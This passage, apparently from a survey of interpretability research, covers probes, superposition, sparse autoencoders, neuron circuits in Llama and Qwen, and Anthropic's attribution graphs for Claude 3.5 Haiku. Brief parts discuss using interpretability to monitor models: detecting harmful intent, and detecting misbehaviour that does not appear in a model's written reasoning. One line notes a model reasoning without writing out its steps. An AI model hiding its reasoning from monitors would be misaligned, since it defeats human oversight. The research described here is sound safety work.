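The country-label problem shows why the first level is weak. A probe could score highly on a model with a real map and on a model with only country labels, so a high score doesn't show which of the two a model has. Joshi and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit all the available evidence.

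At the third level, counterfactuals, researchers can rerun exactly the same prompt with an edit, but it is hard to change only latitude. If the edit also weakens the model's association between Oslo and Norway, researchers can't tell which change altered the answer. Joshi and colleagues therefore consider most counterfactual claims impossible to verify without much more controlled data.

They also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports, often because of verbs such as "encodes", which may mean either that a probe can read the information from the model or that the model uses it in its computation. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable experiments. Their count depends on how readers interpret these verbs, so it is better evidence of confusing language than of false claims.

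### Do different models converge on one picture of reality?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from images. Their main evidence was that better language models matched image models more closely in which items they represented as similar. The match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers left open how to interpret it.

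Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in basic word vectors and in LLMs, and traced them to word co-occurrence in the text that both learn from. Language models may therefore resemble each other only because they learned from similar text. Agreement between text and image models is more interesting because it suggests that both kinds of data reflect some of the same structure in the world. But even complete convergence wouldn't show that any model uses the shared structure to reach its answers.

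### Which facts researchers have located in LLMs

Most facts that researchers have located in LLMs are ones an encyclopedia would list under a name, such as coordinates, dates and capitals. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes an intervention on capitals by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who took a vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it in other prompts. This moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that the model applies one operation to many countries, which is more efficient than storing every pair separately.

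A wrong answer from an LLM doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, and it may answer correctly if asked in a different format. Xun recommends that developers use probes to monitor a model, without assuming that the probes will also work for controlling it.

Nobody seems to have shown that a large model uses a single stored location for all its answers about a place. If it did, changing a city's stored location in the activations should change the model's answers about climate, time zone, neighbouring towns and travel times, all to fit the new location. The published tests changed single neurons or used much smaller models. The largest models in these studies had about 70 billion weights and are now much less capable than the best models, whose developers mostly keep the weights private.

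## The search for a language model's basic parts

To explain how an LLM reaches an answer, researchers need to describe it in terms of its parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates because the network's design already separates them, but for years most researchers thought them unsuitable. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and many researchers turned to tools for finding other units. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to describe than most researchers had thought.

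### Three concepts in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network fits in extra concepts by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest useful example has three concepts (cat, car and piano) in a vector of two numbers, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0) \qquad d_{\text{car}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) \qquad d_{\text{piano}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

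The network stores a concept by adding the concept's direction to the vector. It reads the concept by multiplying the vector and the direction entry by entry, adding up the products, and replacing the total with zero if it is negative.

| Concepts present | Stored vector | Cat reading | Car reading | Piano reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
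| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single concept can be recovered perfectly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out, leaving the same vector as no concepts. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of concepts in ordinary text. It also makes the individual numbers hard to interpret, since the first one is positive for cats and negative for both cars and pianos.

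Larger vectors have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some confusion can remain, as it did between intersections in the taxi model.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to recover the separate directions from an LLM's activations. Nobody gives it a list of concepts. The procedure has five steps:

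1. Researchers run the LLM on a large amount of text and save the activation vectors $x$ from one place in the network.
2. An encoder turns each vector into a longer list of feature activations, $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the list, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction.
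4. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise a loss.
5. Researchers, or another LLM, read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and write a label for it.

The classic loss is

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises large feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. (The decoder's directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate.)

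In the example above, the three directions add up to zero, so the lists (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) both rebuild the vector for "cat" exactly. The second term, the penalty, is $\lambda$ for the first list and $7\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the list with a single active feature.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In 2024, they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Some features therefore affect the output in ways that match their labels.

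### Remainders, dictionary size and practical use

An SAE rarely rebuilds the original vector completely. Suppose the encoder in the small example uses the three concept directions. For "cat and car" it gives the list (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder turns this list into a vector half as long as the original.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing an LLM's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually reduced next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The conversion into computing power relies on extrapolation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but replied that the conversion is hard to do well. Explaining a whole computation would require SAEs at many layers, which could worsen predictions further.

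The list of features also depends on how many the researchers ask for. In a larger dictionary, one feature for dogs may split into several for different breeds, and no size is clearly the right one. A feature for words that begin with S may also stop responding to "short" once the dictionary has a feature for "short" itself, because the loss penalises using both. Researchers call this absorption. It makes the label "begins with S" wrong about an ordinary word, even though the label still looks right.

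A readable feature may not even reflect anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs among several methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. As with probes, the remedy is to compare the results with those from an untrained network.

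In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations did this almost perfectly, even for kinds of prompts missing from the probe's training data. Probes that could use only a few SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. The task favoured ordinary probes, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. SAEs could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, but that is harder to measure.

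### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the case against neurons as basic parts came from measuring the wrong numbers. A feed-forward network computes an activation for each neuron, then mixes the activations into a vector that it adds to the model's running total. Earlier work compared SAE features with the numbers in that mixed vector. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, they could explain the same behaviour with about a hundredth as many parts.

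They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 459,000 neurons. The model had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with "athlete". A circuit is a set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour. To test one, the researchers fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and measured $m$, the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one:

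$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{no neurons})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no neurons})}$$

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. Suppose $m$ is 5 for the whole model, 1 with no neurons and 4.6 with the circuit alone. The faithfulness is then $(4.6 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.9$. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but keeps everything except the circuit, so a good circuit scores close to zero.

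About 200 neurons, selected with an improved method for estimating each neuron's influence, scored nearly perfectly on both measures, roughly matching SAE features. The count excludes the attention heads, which kept running normally. Verb agreement is also an unusually simple behaviour, with only two possible answers.

A harder test used the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic had already traced in one of its own models. The automatic method picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. Arora and colleagues then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions,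 changing just one of the "say a capital" neurons made the model name the state instead of its capital.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do roughly what their labels suggest. But the researchers selected them because their labels were clear, so the explanation leaves out 234 other influential neurons. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un".

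### Are most neurons clean?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original evidence for superposition was a mistake. Cammarata and Chris Olah had produced some of that evidence in 2019, when they found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons, as if to store it for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that design flaws made InceptionV1's last layers messy. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, but these didn't combine unrelated things.

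For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because the two can have different effects. About 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

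The percentage depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection is clear from the neuron's history, but someone who saw only the final neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the count changes with the cut-off for weak activations. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the percentage as a rough guide.

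A better test is whether a label predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text is seldom about anything similar. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

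*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study for Anthropic, looks at what neurons add to the running total. Researchers had mostly labelled neurons by the inputs that activate them, but they can also label a neuron by its output, because it always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel, traditionally John. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the token "John" more likely in both cases, so it has a single function when judged by its output.

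Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

The practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword matching but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found similar results with SAE features. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

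### How much the new results explain

Several researchers doubt that any of this makes LLMs much easier to understand. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because someone can know what most parts of a model respond to and still have little idea how those parts produce an answer.

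The number of parts is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised their model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only some of its feed-forward networks, and the 92.2% excludes one network that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 neurons per token. A complete explanation of even one prediction would therefore be extremely long, although the larger number doesn't make any single neuron harder to label.

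testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the Goodfire results would hold for unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This matters for safety, since labels that work only on ordinary text could fail exactly when a model does something unexpected.

Clean neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition occurs in the running total but not in the neurons. This is plausible because all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B add their outputs to vectors of only 4,096 numbers, so their output directions must overlap.

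This overlap makes the connections between parts hard to interpret. In the two-dimensional example, a neuron that adds "cat" also lowers the raw reading for "car" by half, even if that effect serves no purpose in the network. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that two parts that never interact on real text can still appear to have a strong connection. Even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove this problem. Arora and colleagues ran into a related difficulty when they tried to select the connections in their verb circuits as well as the neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

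### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same test. For example, a network might have two neurons that each add 1 to the score for "are" when the subject is plural and subtract 1 when it is singular. The network writes "are" whenever the total is positive. Either neuron alone always gives the right verb, so a researcher who checked only the chosen verb could name either one as the mechanism. The completeness test catches this mistake because removing the named neuron leaves the other one working.

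In earlier work, Méloux and others checked every possible circuit in small networks. They found that different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could fit several different accounts of what it was computing. Interventions couldn't identify a single correct algorithm, because more than one could pass the causal tests. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers compare each explanation with explicit alternatives and state how uncertain they are.

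For example, in the verb experiments on a full-size model, circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features explained the same behaviour about equally well, with similar numbers of parts. The two descriptions may be compatible, just as a budget can list spending by department or by month. But faithfulness scores can't show which set of parts is more natural, or whether either is natural.

### From labelled parts to a represented situation

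"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would both activate neurons for dogs, cats and chasing. A model of the situation must also record which animal is chasing the other, and a list of active concepts leaves this out. A network might have a few neurons for common combinations, but it can't have one for every combination a text might describe, so it needs some way to link concepts as it reads.

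What a pattern represents may depend partly on where in the text it occurs. In the beaker experiment, researchers could replace the activations for one beaker without changing the other's. A neuron there might be correctly labeled "responds to emptiness", but the label would not indicate which beaker was empty.

The same gap exists for the Dallas question. The 23 neurons show that the model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas". They don't show whether it would use the same "Texas" neurons to answer questions about the state's climate or its neighbours, as one would expect if it had a single map. Othello-GPT is a reason for caution, because researchers have labelled many of its neurons without explaining the whole computation.

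Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to develop SAEs, has moved away from trying to break models down completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Knowing which concepts are active may be enough for some of these purposes, but to establish that a language model has a world model, researchers would also have to show how those concepts combine and change with the situation.

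## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches single answers

To explain an answer, researchers need to know both which concepts were active in the model and which led to which. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace these steps, one prompt at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Two of the paper's cases bear directly on world models. In one, the model names a state capital using a fact that it never writes down. In the other, it picks a rhyme before it starts the line. However, the method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and later studies found less planning in some other models.

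### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in detail. It has six steps:

1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, built from features instead of neurons.
2. Run the real model on one prompt and correct the substitute wherever its numbers differ from the model's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
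4. Delete the features and connections that made little difference.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change the corresponding activations in the real model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The substitute is a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same vector it receives, but a transcoder receives the input of a feed-forward network and predicts the output, so it can replace the computation in between. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the model's running total at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

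$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where JumpReLU replaces any number below a threshold with zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

The substitute is only approximate, with a normalised error of 21.7% on Haiku. Even in a smaller 18-layer model, where the error was about half that, swapping in the best transcoder preserved the top prediction on only 50% of test prompts. The second step corrects this error for one prompt at a time. Researchers add an "error node" wherever the substitute and the model disagree, and they copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly. *Feature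 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses. The match is therefore no evidence that the features explain the answer.

With the attention patterns fixed, contributions simply add up. A feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to a later feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", a feature that makes the word "Austin" more likely. Suppose "say a capital" has an activation of 3 and a connection of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, which gives "say Austin" a total of 5. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows between them. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes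 about nine tenths of the points and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku until researchers test it by intervening on Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. The test is still fairly easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers, and used the layer where the effect was largest.

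### Texas on the way to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The attribution graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut, shown here in simplified form:

```
capital ---> say a capital ---+
                              |
                              v
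Dallas ----> Texas -----> say Austin ---> "Austin"
   |                          ^
   +--------------------------+
            shortcut
```

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the groups of features in the real model.

| Change | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

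The effects inside the model also fitted the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged.

For the swap, the researchers took the California features from a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. The original prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the model combined the injected state with the original request for a capital. This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. Swaps also worked for some places other than US states, but they needed a stronger intervention.

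Haiku seems to store "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin" separately and join them when a question requires both, because a look-up table with one entry per question would have no Texas step to replace. That doesn't amount to a map, since two look-ups in a row would produce the same answer. The "Texas" group in the diagram is also less unified than it looks. One of its features responds to law and government in Texas, which is irrelevant to this question. As with the Texas neurons in Llama, it is unclear whether other questions about the state would use the same group.

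Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the swap on a larger scale in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used one city from each of the 50 states and tried to change each state's answer to every other state's, for a total of 2,450 swaps. The model gave the intended capital in 72.8% of swaps, compared with 0.7% when they changed randomly chosen features. The success rate was 77.8% for questions about who wrote the book a character appears in, but 18.9% for painters' first names.

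For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of the city, state and capital features and counted only the best one, so the 72.8% doesn't measure how often the middle step matters. Some successes may come from changing the "say Austin" features directly, which would work whether or not the model had used Texas as a middle step.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented possible end words for the second line before starting that line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. They asked for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line-break token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

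Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the same features at other positions had no effect on the last word. The features also influenced words earlier in the line. In the graph for "like", they promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model choose a different transition that suited "habit". The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line ended with "a timid hare", so the rabbit features apparently carry some of the animal's meaning as well as the word.

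The suppression test is more convincing than the injections. Strongly activating "green" could push almost any line towards "green", whether or not the model normally plans, and one resulting line described a chatbot that "tried to be helpful and green". When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model used an alternative that it had already activated by itself.

Haiku therefore sometimes represents a word before writing it and fits the preceding words to it. Training a network to predict the next token doesn't prevent this, since a word chosen early can make later predictions easier. But the graph shows two candidate endings, which is far less than a model of the whole line or of the scene with the hungry man and the carrot. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether Haiku hadn't planned in the others or the transcoder had missed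 the relevant features.

### Where tracing fails

The figure of "about a quarter" is an informal estimate of how often the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight, not a measure of accuracy. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The published cases are the successes, which the paper calls a biased sample. They show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku but give little indication of how common those mechanisms are.

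Error nodes can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a message with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Copying the attention patterns causes a different problem. The graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" earlier in the prompt, but left out how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers searched manually and found three features that marked the correct option, but they could only guess at the rest.

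Inactive features can matter too, but the graphs omit them by default. Haiku's "can't answer" features are normally on when it talks to a user, but the names of famous people switch them off. To explain why Haiku made up an answer about somebody obscure, researchers would have to find out why these features were off, and they would have millions of other inactive features to search through.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve. The "say" labels in the diagrams therefore stand for groups of narrower features, which researchers combine by hand. This makes the graph readable, but two researchers might group the features differently, and the grouping makes it hard to check whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

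The substitute may also compute the same numbers in a different way. The same change in both the substitute and the real model had fairly similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Even the number of steps in a graph depends on the type of transcoder. For an analogy about Copenhagen, using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. The Texas swap is better evidence for an intermediate step than the shape of the Dallas graph.

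### Does planning appear in other models?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Ameisen had helped to develop the tracing method, so this is not a fully independent check, but the study used a stricter definition of planning. An internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word or idea (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word or idea (backward planning).

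Reading a future word with a probe doesn't meet either condition. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but doesn't need to plan. Meeting only the first condition isn't enough to show planning either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may have already activated "Austin" at "Texas", but it could write "is" whichever city came next.

The simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Its graphs contained features for the planned word, which activated features for the right article.

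Removing the planning features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features' activations by five corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so the planned word seems to influence the choice partly through intermediate features, as we would expect if the model were working backwards from that word.

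On rhyming, by contrast, the largest Qwen model succeeded about 60% of the time but did little planning before it started the second line. Near the end of that line, features representing that position directed attention back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound to rhyme with. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku.

Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme sound by editing the features at the end of the first line, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original, and had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the wording of the new line led to that rhyme no better than the wording of the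 original did. The largest models did sometimes plan short phrases such as "in the night".

Lindsey and colleagues reported no such test for Haiku, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the standard of proof. Size isn't the only factor, since *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the activations at the line break can redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost as large. A Gemma feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break after a couplet's first line, where a rhyme is needed, but not at the one after the second. The matching Llama feature doesn't respond to line breaks in this way.

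### Splitting the weights instead

Transcoders imitate a network with different parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the network's own weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where $v_c$ determines which pattern of activations a piece responds to and $u_c$ what it adds in response. A small extra term makes up any difference, so the total always equals the original weights.

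There are endless ways to split a matrix into such pieces. The researchers trained the pieces so that the network needs only a few at any token and still works when any combination of the others is weakened or removed. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data. Those pieces would reproduce every answer but reveal nothing about the network, like the stored list of tic-tac-toe games.

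They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It produced about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model used about 205 at each token. Many of them have understandable functions. The method also works on attention, which Anthropic's graphs leave unexplained. There, the researchers found pieces of a single behaviour spread over several attention heads. In one experiment, they edited a piece involved in writing emoticons so that the model tended to put an "o" after the colon. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, but the edit required no training.

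The split is far from perfect. When the researchers kept only the pieces that mattered at each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search also found supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal completely changed the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs, using pieces of weights instead of features. They explain that a graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

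In the earlier example with made-up numbers, "Texas" contributed 2 to "say Austin" and "say a capital" contributed 3. One network might always add the two contributions. Another might add them only when both features are active, and otherwise return zero. Both networks produce the same graph for the Dallas question, with a total of 5. Without "Texas", the total is 3 in the first network and 0 in the second.

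In Anthropic's version of the graph, the contributions add up to the right totals for the original prompt, but only because the researchers copied the attention patterns and error nodes from the real model. The graph can't supply new ones for another prompt, so it describes only one run of the model. An explanation of a world model would have to include the rules, so that someone could put in a different state and work out what the model would do.

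### How far tracing reaches now

Researchers outside Anthropic can now trace open models themselves. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that produces a graph from a single prompt for models with up to 14 billion weights. In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen described their Qwen project as the largest study of feature circuits in open models so far. A major obstacle is that every new model needs its own transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama don't need transcoders.

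Reading the graphs is becoming easier to automate. An experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt. Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic groups with a human's groups for the Dallas graph by using each set to try to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human's for 38. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that language models can also produce useful labels and groups, but its tests covered only 15 graphs from one model.

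Longer outputs are harder to trace because a graph explains one token, and current models write thousands of tokens while they work on a task. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or wording. Detailed published case studies still seem to be limited to Claude 3.5 Haiku and modestly sized open models.

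Google DeepMind's interpretability team, like Anthropic's, has changed its priorities. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Anthropic has developed a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* from an improved version that finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Like a probe, such a tool might detect "Texas" as an intermediate concept between "Dallas" and "Austin" without showing whether the answer depended on it.

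Unwritten steps like these are becoming more important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

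## Essays that explain language models: what they settled and what they left open

Three essays for general readers discuss Othello-GPT and reach quite different conclusions about world models. In 2023 Kenneth Li, lead author of the Othello-GPT study, argued in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* that learning to predict sequences can produce a world model. Mitchell (2025) concluded in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that claims of abstract world models in LLMs were "not yet supported by strong evidence". In June 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further, arguing in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that LLMs have no explicit world models and that this explains many of their failures.

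Li, Mitchell and Marcus disagree partly because they define "world model" differently. They also rely on different evidence. Li and Mitchell mainly discuss small networks that researchers have examined from the inside, whereas Marcus mainly discusses chatbots' mistakes.

### What text can teach in principle

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the first half of Mitchell's essay, mentions a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers were asked whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. They split almost evenly. The statement claimed only that such a model was possible, so the respondents probably disagreed about what text can teach at all, or about the word "understand", which the statement didn't define.

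Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls text "a projection of the world". He says that a network learning to predict text acquires "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of that world.

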